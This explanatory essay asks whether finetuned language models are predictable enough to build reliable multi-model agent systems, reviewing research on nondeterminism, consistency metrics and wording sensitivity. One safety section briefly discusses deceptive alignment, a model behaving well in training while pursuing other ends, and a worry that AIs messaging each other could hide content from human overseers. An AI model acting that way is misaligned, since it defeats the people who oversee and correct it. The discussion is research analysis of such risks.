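# Whether finetuned models behave predictably enough to be composed into a reliable agent system

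## What is being composed, and what "predictable" means

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and produces text by drawing tokens from those probabilities one at a time. Developers first train it on a very large body of general text, which is called pretraining. Many then finetune it, which means training it further for a narrower job. An agent system combines several such models with software tools and ordinary code to carry out a task, such as settling a refund or placing an order. Each model in the system, with its own prompt and output format, is one component. Engineers often test components separately and hope to infer from the results how the whole system will behave. This inference is reliable only if the finetuned models are predictable, and "predictable" can refer to several properties, some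 of which a model may have without the others.

### What finetuning changes

A pretrained model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers by which the network multiplies its inputs. Supervised finetuning (SFT) adjusts those weights on pairs of an input x and a desired output y to lower the loss −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), where yₜ is the t-th token of y. This makes the model assign more probability to each token of the desired output. SFT on recorded sequences of an agent's actions and observations is called trajectory finetuning. Both procedures make outputs like the examples more likely on inputs like the examples, but neither writes a rule into the model, so only testing can show what it does on other inputs.

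Adjusting every weight takes a lot of memory, so many developers train low-rank adapters (LoRA) instead. They freeze a d × k weight matrix W and learn a correction BA, where B is d × r and A is r × k. The layer then uses W + BA. If d and k are both 4,096 and r is 8, W holds about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A together hold about 65,500. Several components can therefore share one copy of the pretrained model, each with its own small adapter, but they also inherit any weaknesses in that model.

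Reinforcement learning replaces the example answer with a score. The model produces several outputs for one input, a program or a human rater scores them, and training makes the better-scoring outputs more likely and the others less likely. For a component that writes database queries, the score might depend on whether the query returned the right rows. Such a score doesn't specify how the model should reach the result, so training has more freedom than it does with a fixed example. Developers can apply reinforcement learning to all the weights or only to an adapter.

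### What an agent system is

*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) defines an agent system as a directed graph. Each node is a model with a system prompt and a set of tools, and the edges carry messages between nodes and the conditions that decide which node runs next. A node's interface is the set of names, formats and schemas through which it receives input and calls tools or other nodes. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) points out that a language model may choose the next tool call itself, or ordinary code may fix the sequence and call a model only at set points. Fixing the sequence in code removes one source of variation, since the models then affect only what passes between nodes.

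When all the nodes in a workflow use the same model and differ only in prompts and tools, one agent can play their roles in turn within a single conversation. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* proves that the two arrangements give the same distribution of transcripts, provided that every role reads the same history, the tools are deterministic, routing depends only on the visible history, and token selection is deterministic or uses shared randomness. In the experiments, a single agent matched such workflows at lower cost because it could reuse earlier computation on the shared text. The result does not cover separately finetuned components, because their weights differ, or components that see only their own narrow input.

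### Why people build from components

Cost is the most common argument. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, a position paper linked to the chipmaker NVIDIA, estimates that a model of 7 billion weights is 10 to 30 times cheaper to serve than one of 70 to 175 billion, and that finetuning a small model takes a few GPU-hours. It also argues that small models can follow formats more reliably. In an agent system, the model's output is often read by code written for one format, and a model trained only on that format should stray from it less often than a generalist. This is a reasonable expectation, but the size of the effect has to be measured.

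The saving comes from the small models, and dividing the work can cost money. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) compared a single agent with a pair in which one agent planned and the other executed. The single agent was consistently more cost-efficient. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the pair scored 6.8 percentage points higher on ERPNext, a business-management platform where many tasks chain dependent records, but the single agent did slightly better on ServiceNow. *Beyond Generalist LLMs* (2026) favours specialisation more strongly. It compared a specialist system for business workflows with two general coding assistants, Cline and Roo, on ten workflows using the same underlying model. The specialist made fewer tool-call errors and used over 95% fewer tokens. However, its specialisation came from prompts, tools and fixed orchestration, not finetuning, and the experiment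 did not separate their effects.

Separate testing is the second attraction. In the design that Singh, Bastos and Mulang' (2026), in *Position*, recommend for routine business tasks, a small model only turns a request into a structured record, and a database and a deterministic program do the rest. Let E be the event that the record is correct. If the program is sound and the database supplies the relevant facts, the system can go wrong only when the record is wrong, so

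Pr[system wrong] ≤ Pr[not E].

Here, measuring one component gives an upper bound on the whole system's failure rate, at least for inputs like those in the test, because the path contains only one model. A second model after the first would add its own errors, and this simple bound would no longer hold.

In *Coalitions of Large Language Models Increase the Robustness of AI Agents*, Mangal, Mak and colleagues at IBM (2024) divided tool use into planning the calls, filling in their parameters and writing the reply, and assigned these jobs to different off-the-shelf models. They compared this coalition on 114 test cases with a system that used one 13-billion-weight model finetuned for tool use. The finetuned model planned better, at 85.4% against 75.7%, but its system completed the whole procedure correctly in only 48.2% of cases against 58.6%, so anyone choosing by planning score would have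 chosen the worse system. The finetuned model was weaker at filling in parameters, and Mangal and colleagues note that finetuned models often broke the required format, which made later steps fail. The experiment is a poor test of finetuning itself, because the coalition included much larger models and its code could repair plans that named non-existent tools.

Some failures arise only when one agent passes work to another. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026) simulates a company with 11 role-specialised agents in six departments and checks the state of the company's databases afterwards. Current models had trouble delegating, passing on context and supplying the right parameters. A test that gives each role complete and correct input would miss many of these errors.

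### The safety hope, and the doubts about it

Some researchers also see components as a route to safer AI. Eric Drexler, who had already argued for "open agencies" over opaque, unitary agents, made this case in a spring 2023 post, *Role Architectures*. Making a general-purpose model behave well in every circumstance looks very hard, but making it behave acceptably in one role, with designated inputs and a limited set of actions, is a much less demanding goal. Drexler wants tasks to be episodic, each starting from the same fixed weights with no memory of the last. He also wants to limit the stakes of any single output, with other models and people reviewing plans before anyone carries them out, one step at a time. Such a system could use models that usually do roughly what people want and occasionally make serious mistakes. But a designer still has to know how often those mistakes occur and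 whether the reviewing models overlook the same ones.

Paul Christiano, who had helped incubate the evaluation group ARC Evals, made a related argument in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (July 2023). He considered agents whose parts solve tasks that humans understand and communicate through interfaces that humans understand. Such an agent can reach a given level of overall ability with weaker individual models. Christiano expected this to reduce the chance of deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well in training while pursuing other ends, because he tied that risk to the complexity of whatever developers optimise end to end. Decomposition also gives people more places to see what the system is doing and to intervene. Christiano called the post an outline rather than a complete or convincing argument, and remained ambivalent about speeding up work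 on such agents.

Readers of both posts had doubts. One commenter on *Role Architectures* expected that AIs talking to each other in human language would start encoding content that human readers cannot see, and that further training would make this worse. Drexler agreed that human language does not guarantee interpretability and thought it unwise to rely on it. He relied more on checking the resulting plans, which have to name concrete actions and can come with explanations that people test. He thus kept the final check but gave up much of the hope of reading the messages between components. He also conceded in a footnote that reinforcement learning from human feedback could create strong preferences in the model itself.

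The reader who objected to Christiano expected developers to train agents end to end in complicated environments, which would put no pressure on the agents to keep to steps that people can follow. Finetuning each component separately avoids this problem, but if a developer later trains all the components together on the final score, the messages between them can drift away from what the interface's author intended. People may also fail to understand a system even when they understand its parts. An engineer, for example, can know how every transistor in a computer works without being able to explain what a neural network running on it has learned.

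### A purchasing system, and four questions to ask of it

In this invented example, a company receives purchase requests from its staff by email and handles them with four finetuned models. The first classifies each request as a new order, a repeat order, a return or a question. The second extracts the item, quantity, site, supplier and deadline. The third writes the tool call that enters the order in the purchasing database, and the fourth checks that call against the original email. Each model is right on 95% of its own test set.

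The extractor has run-to-run consistency if it returns the same fields each time it receives the same email. A separate question is whether it behaves equivalently when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't, as when a colleague rewords the email or a programmer renames "site" to "location" in the extractor's instructions. A model can give the same output every time for each version and still treat the two versions differently. For the wording of instructions, the usual measure is instruction sensitivity, the standard deviation of the model's task score across differently worded instructions for the same task.

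The company may also finetune the extractor again, either adding a month of new emails to the training data or changing only the random seed. The new copy may still score 95% but get a different 5% wrong, which matters if someone has tuned the other components to the old copy's behavior.

The remaining question is whether anyone can forecast how often the system will fail in use. This rate is the chance of getting one complete input wrong (the failure probability per demand), and it depends on the mix of inputs the system meets (the operational profile). Suppose the classifier is right on 99% of requests that use the company's form and 91% of those in free text. Its accuracy is 95% on a test set with equal numbers of each. If four in five real requests are free text, accuracy falls to 92.6% and the failure rate rises from 5% to 7.4%, although the model has not changed.

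Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) give a similar list in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They measure consistency across runs, robustness to faults, paraphrases and altered tool formats, and the severity of failures. They use "predictability" more narrowly, to mean how well an agent's stated confidence matches its success. None of their twelve metrics covers retraining. They tested 15 general-purpose models and found that over two years of releases, reliability improved only slightly while accuracy improved much more. This suggests that reliability shouldn't be inferred from accuracy, but they did not measure the effects of finetuning for a narrow job.

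An agent can score high on Rabanser and colleagues' measure of outcome consistency without being correct. For a task on which an agent succeeds in a share p of its runs, the score is (2p − 1)², which they average over tasks. It equals 1 when the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 when p = 0.5. Suppose version A of the purchasing classifier gets the same 95 emails out of 100 right on every run, while version B has a 95% chance of getting each email right on each run. Both are 95% accurate, but over many runs A scores 1 and B scores 0.81.

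Although A and B are both 95% accurate, the company would need to handle their errors differently. Running B again and comparing the answers will expose many of its mistakes. A will repeat its five errors however often the company runs it, but an engineer who finds out what those five emails have in common can send similar ones to a person.

With 200 emails in a test set, each figure has a margin of error of about three percentage points either way from chance alone. The tool-call writer was tested on correct fields, but in use it will receive whatever the extractor produces, and no contract states what either may assume about the other. If 95% of the tool calls in the checker's test set were good, a checker that approved everything would also score 95%. Multiplying the four figures gives an estimate that the system will place the right order about 81% of the time, but only on assumptions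 that none of the four tests examined.

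## Whether the same input gives the same behaviour

If the purchasing company sends its extractor the same email twice, it may get back two different records. Some of this variation is intended, since the software that runs the model normally chooses among likely tokens at random. The rest comes from rounding in the server's arithmetic and remains when a developer turns the random choice off.

### Why repeated runs differ

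At each step, the model computes a score zᵢ for every token i that it could produce next. The serving software turns these scores into probabilities,

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

and draws one token. T is the temperature, which the developer sets. Suppose that only two tokens are plausible and that their scores are 2 and 1. The software picks the first 73% of the time at T = 1 and 88% of the time at T = 0.5. At "temperature zero" it skips the draw and always takes the token with the highest score.

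Small chances of picking a less likely token add up over a long output. If a purchase record takes 50 tokens and the most likely token has a 99% chance at every step, only about 60% of runs will pick it every time. Many of the other runs will differ in ways that don't matter, such as a word in a comment field, but some may have a different quantity or site.

Setting the temperature to zero should end this variation, but in practice it doesn't. Horace He explained why in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025). Computers store most of a model's numbers with a fixed number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. He found that when a model generates text, the order doesn't depend on which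 parallel parts of the GPU, the chip running the model, finish first, though many engineers had assumed it did. When he multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, the results matched to the last bit every time.

The order of the additions changes with the server's workload. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch. The GPU programs that carry out each operation, called kernels, split long sums into pieces to keep the whole chip busy, and how they split them depends on the size of the batch. The same email can therefore produce slightly different scores at busy and quiet times. An operator who replayed the whole batch would get the same result, but a user can't see or control the other requests in it.

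A rounding difference changes the output only when two tokens are nearly tied. But one changed token can change the rest of the answer, because the model chooses each token based on the ones before it. Horace He asked Qwen3-235B, a large model with public weights, to describe the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. He got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They split at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

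He then rewrote the kernels for the three operations that involve long sums, so that they add in a fixed order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical, but the new kernels were slower. A server running an 8-billion-weight model took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 short requests with the ordinary kernels, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after He improved one kernel. These figures describe an early version that He had done little to speed up. The developers of SGLang, a widely used serving program, soon built a deterministic mode on the same kernels, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes.

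Engineers can thus remove this source of variation completely, but only for a fixed combination of hardware and software, since an upgrade to either may change the outputs. They also need control of the server, which a company has if it hosts its own finetuned models but not if it rents them through a provider's interface. Finally, the input must be identical. In the purchasing system, the model that writes the tool call gets the same input twice only if the classifier and the extractor repeat their outputs exactly.

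Rounding also affects finetuning by reinforcement learning. The software that generates sample outputs and the software that computes the weight updates round differently, so the updates apply to a model slightly different from the one that produced the outputs. In He's experiment on mathematics problems, the reward collapsed partway through training when he ignored this difference. Training ran smoothly when he corrected for it statistically or made the two calculations give identical results.

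### Measuring repeated success

If a component succeeds on a task with probability p in each independent run, it has a 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ chance of succeeding at least once in k runs and a pᵏ chance of succeeding every time. Researchers call the averages of these figures over all the tasks in a test pass@k and pass^k, respectively. Outcome consistency, the measure from the previous section, is the average of (2p − 1)² over tasks.

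An agent's success rate can be much lower when it must succeed in all of k runs (pass^k) than in a single run. According to The Working Prototype's *build for reliability*, a newsletter article, the best agents on the retail tasks of τ-bench, a 2024 simulation of customer service, succeeded on fewer than half the tasks in one run and on fewer than a quarter in all of eight runs. Later models do much better on it. If the eight-run figure was close to a quarter, the successes must have clustered on certain tasks, because an agent with a 50% chance on every task would have succeeded in all eight runs on only 0.4% of them.

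Three components can all be right 90% of the time and still score very differently:

| Chance of success on each task | Average | pass@5 | pass^5 | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on every task | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| 1 on half the tasks, 0.8 on the other half | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| 1 on nine tenths of tasks, 0 on one tenth | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

Which component is best depends on the rest of the system. If ordinary code can recognise a bad output and ask again, a component with a 0.9 chance of success on every task will almost always produce a good output within five tries. Retries don't help a component with fixed failures, like version A of the classifier, but it suits a company that repeats the same orders every week. Over five weeks, it will process 90% of the orders correctly every time, compared with 59% for the component with a 0.9 chance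 on every task.

Pass^5 is the chance of getting the same task right five times, not the chance of getting five different tasks right. If five tasks are drawn at random from the same mix, all three components have the same chance of succeeding on every one, 0.9⁵ or 59%. The average success rate alone determines how many failures to expect, and repeated-run measures show how those failures are distributed across tasks.

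Outcome consistency also does not measure what the component produced. If an extractor names a different wrong supplier each time it runs on an email, it fails every time and so scores 1 for that email, the same as if it had named the same wrong supplier each time. The component that receives these records would have to handle quite different errors in the two cases.

Both measures need more runs than most tests include. If a developer estimates the success rate p from K runs, the expected consistency score is (2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/K, which is too high unless p is 0 or 1. A component that succeeds half the time on every task should score 0, but with five runs per task it will score 0.2 on average. Five successes in a row are also weak evidence that a component is reliable on a given task, since a component with p = 0.9 produces them 59% of the time. A developer would need 59 straight successes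 to rule out a failure rate above 5% with 95% confidence.

### Fifteen general-purpose models

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University applied these ideas to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They dropped the other 24 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them. According to the paper, each agent tried each task five times at temperature zero, so that any variation would come from sources other than random sampling.

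The experiment does not completely isolate those sources. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, ran at their default settings because providers don't let users set their temperature. GAIA agents browse the live web, and τ-bench agents talk to a simulated user whose replies may vary. Some of the measured inconsistency may therefore have come from outside the model under test.

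Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* gives outcome consistency scores from 0.55 to 0.87 across the two benchmarks combined. The researchers also compared how often an agent used each type of action, such as a search or a file edit, and the order in which it used them. They measured differences in order by counting the fewest insertions, deletions and replacements that would turn one run's list of actions into another's, then dividing by the length of the longer list. Agreement ranged from 0.77 to 0.90 on the types of action and from 0.58 to 0.78 on their order. All 15 agents scored lower on order than on type, by 0.09 to 0.19. An agent that uses the same tools in a different order may still finish the task, but an engineer can't easily write a test that expects a particular sequence.

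Resource use varied too. The researchers divided the standard deviation of each agent's resource use by its mean and converted the result to a score between 0 and 1. Scores on GAIA ranged from 0.54 to 0.77, which correspond to standard deviations of about 62% and 26% of the mean, respectively. This variation matters in a larger system if the next component stops waiting after a fixed time.

Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports an accuracy of 60.3% and an outcome consistency of 0.795. These figures fit three runs of each of the 26 tasks, not the five runs that the paper describes. If there were three runs, the agent got the same result every time on 20 tasks and had both successes and failures on the other six.

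Readers may see much lower scores for the same agents because the researchers later corrected their formula. AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper*, the team's announcement of the first version, put outcome consistency between 30% and 75%. The original formula overestimated the spread of the results, and the software then gave any task with mixed outcomes a score of zero. The old figure was therefore the share of tasks on which all runs had the same outcome, which is still informative. In Princeton University's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a table from before the correction, the least consistent of 13 agents succeeded in 65.4% of its runs but had the same outcome every time on only eight of the 26 tasks. The most consistent agent did so on 20 tasks.

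Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more ways to solve a task and so varies more between runs. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and some of the smaller models' consistency may come from failing the same tasks repeatedly. The consistency score is the average of (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate on a task. It cannot fall below (2a − 1)², where a is the agent's overall accuracy, so an agent that nearly always fails will score as fairly consistent. Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA includes an agent with 12.9% accuracy, for which the lowest possible score is 0.55. Its consistency is 0.84, the same as that of an agent with 79.2% accuracy.

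Low accuracy doesn't explain every high consistency score. Another agent on that page was right 25.7% of the time and scored 0.82 for consistency, well above the minimum of 0.24 at that accuracy. It seems to have had a fairly stable set of tasks it could do. This result is more encouraging for someone building components, because a small model with a stable set of successes could be useful if the system sends it only those tasks.

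The small gain in reliability over two years of releases came mostly on τ-bench. Reliability hardly improved on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable. Rabanser and colleagues think τ-bench's fixed tools may make consistent behaviour easier than the open web does in GAIA, though they note that the benchmarks also differ in other ways. If they are right, a component with a narrow job and few permitted actions should vary less than these general agents did on GAIA.

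The researchers also had GPT-4o reword each instruction five times, with typos and abbreviations. In separate tests, they renamed fields and reformatted dates and times in the tools' replies, and made tools fail at random. Each robustness score is the accuracy under the change divided by the ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. For both benchmarks combined, the scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.96 for rewording, 0.82 to 1.00 for altered formats and 0.81 to 1.00 for tool failures. Rewording did more harm on GAIA, where the lowest score was 0.66. An agent that misreads a GAIA question can start the wrong search, while τ-bench limits the agent's actions, so a misreading is less likely to lead to further errors.

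The high scores for tool failures may overstate how well agents handle them. Rabanser and colleagues triggered a fault in 20% of calls, but in their published pseudocode the testing software makes up to three attempts to recover, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%, before it passes the fault to the agent. If the experiments followed that code, an agent saw a fault in only about 2% of its calls. The altered formats were also mild compared with a real change of database or software version, as they acknowledge.

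### Which parts of a tool call vary

An agent can choose the right tool but give it the wrong arguments, and in a system of several models, the next model often reads those arguments. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, measured tool choice and arguments separately. Six models each ran 19 tasks, such as finding a contact or scheduling a meeting, ten times, which produced 1,140 records of tool calls. The ten simulated tools always gave the same reply to the same call, so all the variation came from the models. This makes the test cleaner than the Princeton one, but Yagubyan ran it at temperature 1, so the results include the full effect of random sampling.

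He compared the tool-name sequences in each pair of runs using the edit-distance measure that Rabanser and colleagues used for the order of actions. For the arguments, he took the name-and-value pairs at each step and divided the number found in both runs by the number of distinct pairs found in either. If a call in one run is for 10 chairs for the Leeds site and the call in another is for 12, the runs share two of four distinct pairs (the item and the site) and score 0.5. The average was 0.87 for tool sequences and 0.69 for arguments. These averages somewhat exaggerate the difference between tools and arguments, because two runs that call different tools at the same step usually score 0 on the arguments too.

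Even at temperature 1, these agents agreed on the order of tools more closely than the Princeton agents agreed on the order of actions. The tasks and models differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of temperature. Yagubyan's tasks needed only about two or three tool calls each, and short tasks with clear instructions leave fewer opportunities to diverge. In his test, vague requests such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow" lowered argument consistency from 0.72 to 0.52, a larger effect than the differences between models. GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, scored highest on both measures, which fits the Princeton finding about model size.

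Yagubyan then split the combinations of model and task into two halves by how consistent their tool sequences were. The agents were correct in 90.2% of runs in the more consistent half and 61.2% in the less consistent half. He proposes that developers use the similarity of tool sequences to judge reliability when they have no correct answers to compare with. It could work as a rough warning, but the correlation with correctness was only 0.32. Part of that correlation also came from the scoring, because Yagubyan counted a run as wrong if it left out a required tool, and a tool that appears in only some runs also lowers the similarity. The method can't detect a model that makes the same mistake every time.

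He found no significant link between argument consistency and correctness, and concluded that the variation in arguments was harmless. That conclusion depends on his tools and scoring. His contact search ignores capital letters, so "Alice" and "alice" give the same result, and his scoring checked only key arguments against expected patterns. In a purchasing database, changing an order from 10 chairs to 12 would change the result. Before accepting variation in an argument, a developer has to know how the tool or the next component uses that argument.

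Yagubyan also reports that 60% of the first differences between runs appeared in the first two steps, and recommends monitoring those steps. With tasks this short, the first two steps are most of the run, so the figure may not hold for longer tasks. The study is also limited by having one author, only 19 tasks, and models that were already old when it appeared in April 2026. Yagubyan excluded Claude Haiku 3.5 because more than 15% of its tool calls were malformed, but people who connect models to code would particularly want to measure that failure.

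### Repeated runs of a finetuned component

Both studies tested general-purpose models, and neither compared a model before and after finetuning for one task. The purchasing company therefore can't use their figures to predict how consistent its four models will be. Yagubyan suggests that training causes the pattern he found. Examples of tool use tend to show the same sequence of tools for the same kind of task, while the names, dates and search terms vary, so training may fix the sequence more firmly than the details. He didn't test this interpretation.

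Narrow finetuning may reduce variation between repeated runs. If the delivery site appears in the same field and format in every training example, the model should put nearly all its probability on that format for similar emails. Random sampling will then rarely pick anything else, and rounding errors will rarely change the result. Finetuning is less likely to help when an email names two sites. The training examples may not show which one to choose, so the model may give nearly equal probability to both at the token that determines where the goods go.

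The company can test this without waiting for better studies. It could take a sample of real emails, run the extractor many times on each, with the server and temperature it intends to use, and compare the records field by field. The test should include busy periods, since batch size affects the result. A single score for the whole record would hide the difference between a supplier's name that varies only in punctuation and a quantity that changes from 10 to 12.

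## How finetuning changes sensitivity to wording

Even if the purchasing company's extractor always returned the same record for the same email, it might return different records for two colleagues who ordered the same chairs in different words. Staff word each email differently, while the extractor's instruction changes only when a programmer edits it. Researchers have studied the effects of rewording both the emails and the instruction, but mostly in separate experiments, and the work on finetuning mainly concerns the instruction.

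### How far answers depend on wording

In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), Faghih, Cheng and colleagues at the University of Maryland reworded the questions themselves and tested 13 models, from Qwen3-0.6B (0.6 billion weights) to GPT-4.1. They used two benchmarks of factual questions (SimpleQA and TruthfulQA) and two of mathematics problems (GSM8K and MATH-500). GPT-4.1-mini wrote several paraphrases of each question, and the researchers discarded any that shared 80% or more of its words with the original. GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether each remaining paraphrase asked for the same thing, and a smaller model checked that the original and the paraphrase implied each other.

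Average accuracy usually changed by 0 to 5 percentage points, and by 7.3 points at most. The answers to individual questions changed much more. On up to 23% of questions, the verdict on the model's answer to the original wording differed from the most common verdict across all the wordings. Up to 47% of the sets of paraphrases contained conflicting verdicts. The highest figures both came from Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model, on mathematics. For GPT-4.1 on GSM8K, the figures were 3% and 15%.

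Accuracy can stay the same because gains and losses cancel. On TruthfulQA, Qwen3-1.7B scored 16.9% both with the original wording and by the most common verdict, yet about 5.7% of the questions went from right to wrong and another 5.7% from wrong to right. About 12% more moved between a wrong answer and no answer, because the factual benchmarks also allow the verdict "not attempted". The headline rates for those benchmarks therefore include many changes that don't affect accuracy. These changes still matter in a larger system, because code can send a missing answer to a person but will usually pass on a wrong one.

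Faghih and colleagues also report the share of questions that a model answers correctly in at least one wording and the share that it answers correctly in every wording. These correspond to pass@k and pass^k, with k wordings in place of k runs. On TruthfulQA, the gap between them was wide even for strong models:

| Model | Original wording | Any wording | Every wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 47.4% | 68.3% | 31.9% |
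| GPT-3.5 | 52.3% | 69.0% | 29.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 76.3% | 85.7% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 81.8% | 87.6% | 69.8% |

The researchers treat accuracy on at least one wording as an estimate of what the model knows, and accuracy on every wording as what it can do reliably. Both depend on how many wordings they tried, because adding a wording can only raise the first figure and lower the second. The paper gives two different values for accuracy on every wording in the mathematics benchmarks (70.0% and 87.2% for GPT-4.1 on GSM8K), so the TruthfulQA figures are safer to rely on.

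Some of the conflict may come from faulty paraphrases. People who checked a sample agreed with the automatic filter on 92.4% of the GSM8K pairs, and each question had about 8.4 paraphrases. If the other 7.6% had changed in meaning and were spread evenly, about half the questions would have at least one faulty paraphrase. The researchers repeated the GSM8K analysis using only paraphrases that GPT-5 also accepted. The share of questions on which the verdicts differed fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1, but it stayed near 13% for GPT-3.5 and rose slightly for Qwen3-0.6B. Faulty paraphrases seem to explain a good part of the small effect in the strongest models but little of the large effect in weak ones.

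Run-to-run variation, rather than wording, may also have caused some of the changes. The models always output the most likely token, which the researchers expected to rule out random differences, but a shared server can still return different answers to identical requests. The researchers describe no control in which a model answered the same wording repeatedly.

Larger Qwen3 models were generally less sensitive to wording, and letting a model reason at length before answering also helped. But across repeated runs, Rabanser et al. and Yagubyan found small models at least as consistent as large ones. A company that picks a small model for its consistency across repeated runs may therefore get one that is more sensitive to how people phrase their requests.

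As a remedy, Faghih and colleagues told each model to write several paraphrases of a question, use them to work out what the user meant and then give a single answer. On part of SimpleQA, this raised the share of correct answers for six of seven models, but the gains were small and often came with many more wrong answers. GPT-3.5 went from 9.2% correct and 39.5% wrong to 12.3% correct and 68.2% wrong, because it declined to answer far less often. It also got a smaller share of the questions it attempted right. This would make it worse as a component that should hand over cases it can't settle. GPT-4.1's share of correct answers rose by 2.4 points, with almost no increase in wrong ones.

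### One model before and after finetuning

To measure the effect of finetuning, Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, tested the same model before and after it. The task was a narrow one that a component might have, deciding whether a passage of text answers a search query. Choi used a single instruction throughout training, as a developer normally would.

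If M₁ … M_K are a model's scores under K instructions and M̄ is their mean, its instruction sensitivity is the standard deviation

S = √( Σ (Mₖ − M̄)² / (K − 1) ).

A model that scores 0.70, 0.72 and 0.74 under three instructions has a sensitivity of 0.02. Choi used ten evaluation instructions, drafted by GPT-5.5 and screened by hand. None was identical to a training instruction.

The training data came from MS MARCO, a collection of search queries and passages. Each of 5,000 queries supplied one relevant passage and one irrelevant one, for 10,000 examples. Choi trained a low-rank adapter for each model with three random seeds. In the test, an ordinary search program picked 100 passages per query and the model ranked them by

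log P("Relevant") − log P("Irrelevant").

The score, nDCG@10, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the most relevant passages are near the top of the first ten. One training instruction was just the question of whether the passage answers the query. A more detailed one added a strict definition of relevance and a rule to reject passages that only share the query's topic.

| Model | Sensitivity before | After training on the short instruction | After training on the detailed instruction |
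|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0905 | 0.0265 | 0.0299 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0332 | 0.0143 | 0.0152 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0126 | 0.0086 | 0.0189 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0086 | 0.0059 | 0.0083 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.0174 | 0.0165 | 0.0155 |

At the two smaller Qwen3 sizes, finetuning cut sensitivity by 54% to 71%, whichever instruction Choi used. The models also got better at the task. Before training, the 1.7B model scored from 0.20 to 0.48 depending on the instruction, with a mean of 0.37. After training on the short instruction, its mean was 0.52 and its worst score was 0.48, slightly above its previous best. Someone building a component from a small model can therefore reasonably expect finetuning to make it less dependent on the exact prompt.

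At 8B, sensitivity was lower to begin with, and the direction of the change depended on the training instruction. Sensitivity fell with the short instruction and rose with the detailed one. When Choi resampled the test queries 10,000 times, neither change was distinguishable from zero, but the difference between them was. That difference was 0.0103, with a 95% interval from 0.0021 to 0.0173, and it had the same sign for all three seeds. Another detailed instruction gave nearly the same difference from the short one. Gemma-2-9B showed a difference in the same direction, though its interval included zero, and Mistral-7B showed no such pattern. The intervals reflect only the choice of queries, and three training runs are too few to say how much the result would vary with retraining.

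Finetuning with the detailed training instruction raised the 8B model's mean score from 0.710 to 0.729, but its score on the shortest evaluation instruction fell from 0.702 to 0.690. A programmer who later shortened the prompt to save tokens could end up with a slightly worse component than the original model.

Choi doesn't explain why the training instructions had different effects. They differ in both length and detail, so either could be responsible. They also may not describe quite the same task. The detailed ones rule out passages that only touch on the subject, while the two evaluation instructions that Choi prints in full use the looser criterion of the short training instruction. A model trained on the detailed instructions might do worse on those two because it has learned a stricter standard of relevance.

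Instruction sensitivity also can't detect changes that cancel out. If one instruction makes the model misjudge one set of passages and another makes it misjudge a different set of the same size, the average scores may match and S may be close to zero. The Maryland results suggest that this happens often when people reword questions. In Choi's experiment, finetuning may therefore have steadied the average scores more than the judgments on individual passages. The experiment did not measure how much those judgments changed.

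### Why researchers disagree about finetuning

Other researchers' conclusions seem to conflict. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, list supervised finetuning among four factors that make models less sensitive. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis at the University of Potsdam, states that standard instruction tuning raises average performance but leaves sensitivity largely unchanged. Instruction tuning is finetuning on a broad mix of tasks, each with an instruction and an answer, so that a model learns to follow instructions in general.

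Qin and colleagues compared base models, which have had only pretraining, with the instruct or chat versions that the same developers released. Their 50 models were all open ones, and they gave each multiple-choice question in five templates that differed in details such as capital letters and separators. They did not simply count changed answers. Instead, they masked words in the question and recorded how the log-odds of the correct answer, v, responded. For two words a and b, the interaction is

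I = v(a, b) − v(a) − v(b) + v(neither),

which is the part of the effect that appears only when both words are present. In the phrase "green hand", for instance, the two words together can mean a beginner, which neither does alone. The researchers calculated such terms for larger groups of words too and measured how much the important ones changed between templates, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 2 (every sign reversed).

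The models scored between 1.27 and 1.75, and almost every instruct model scored lower than its base model. This also held when the researchers paraphrased and reordered the instructions of open-ended tasks. Larger models, models that use all their weights for every token, and models with a worked example in the prompt were also less sensitive to wording. The first example usually helped most, so a developer can try adding one before finetuning.

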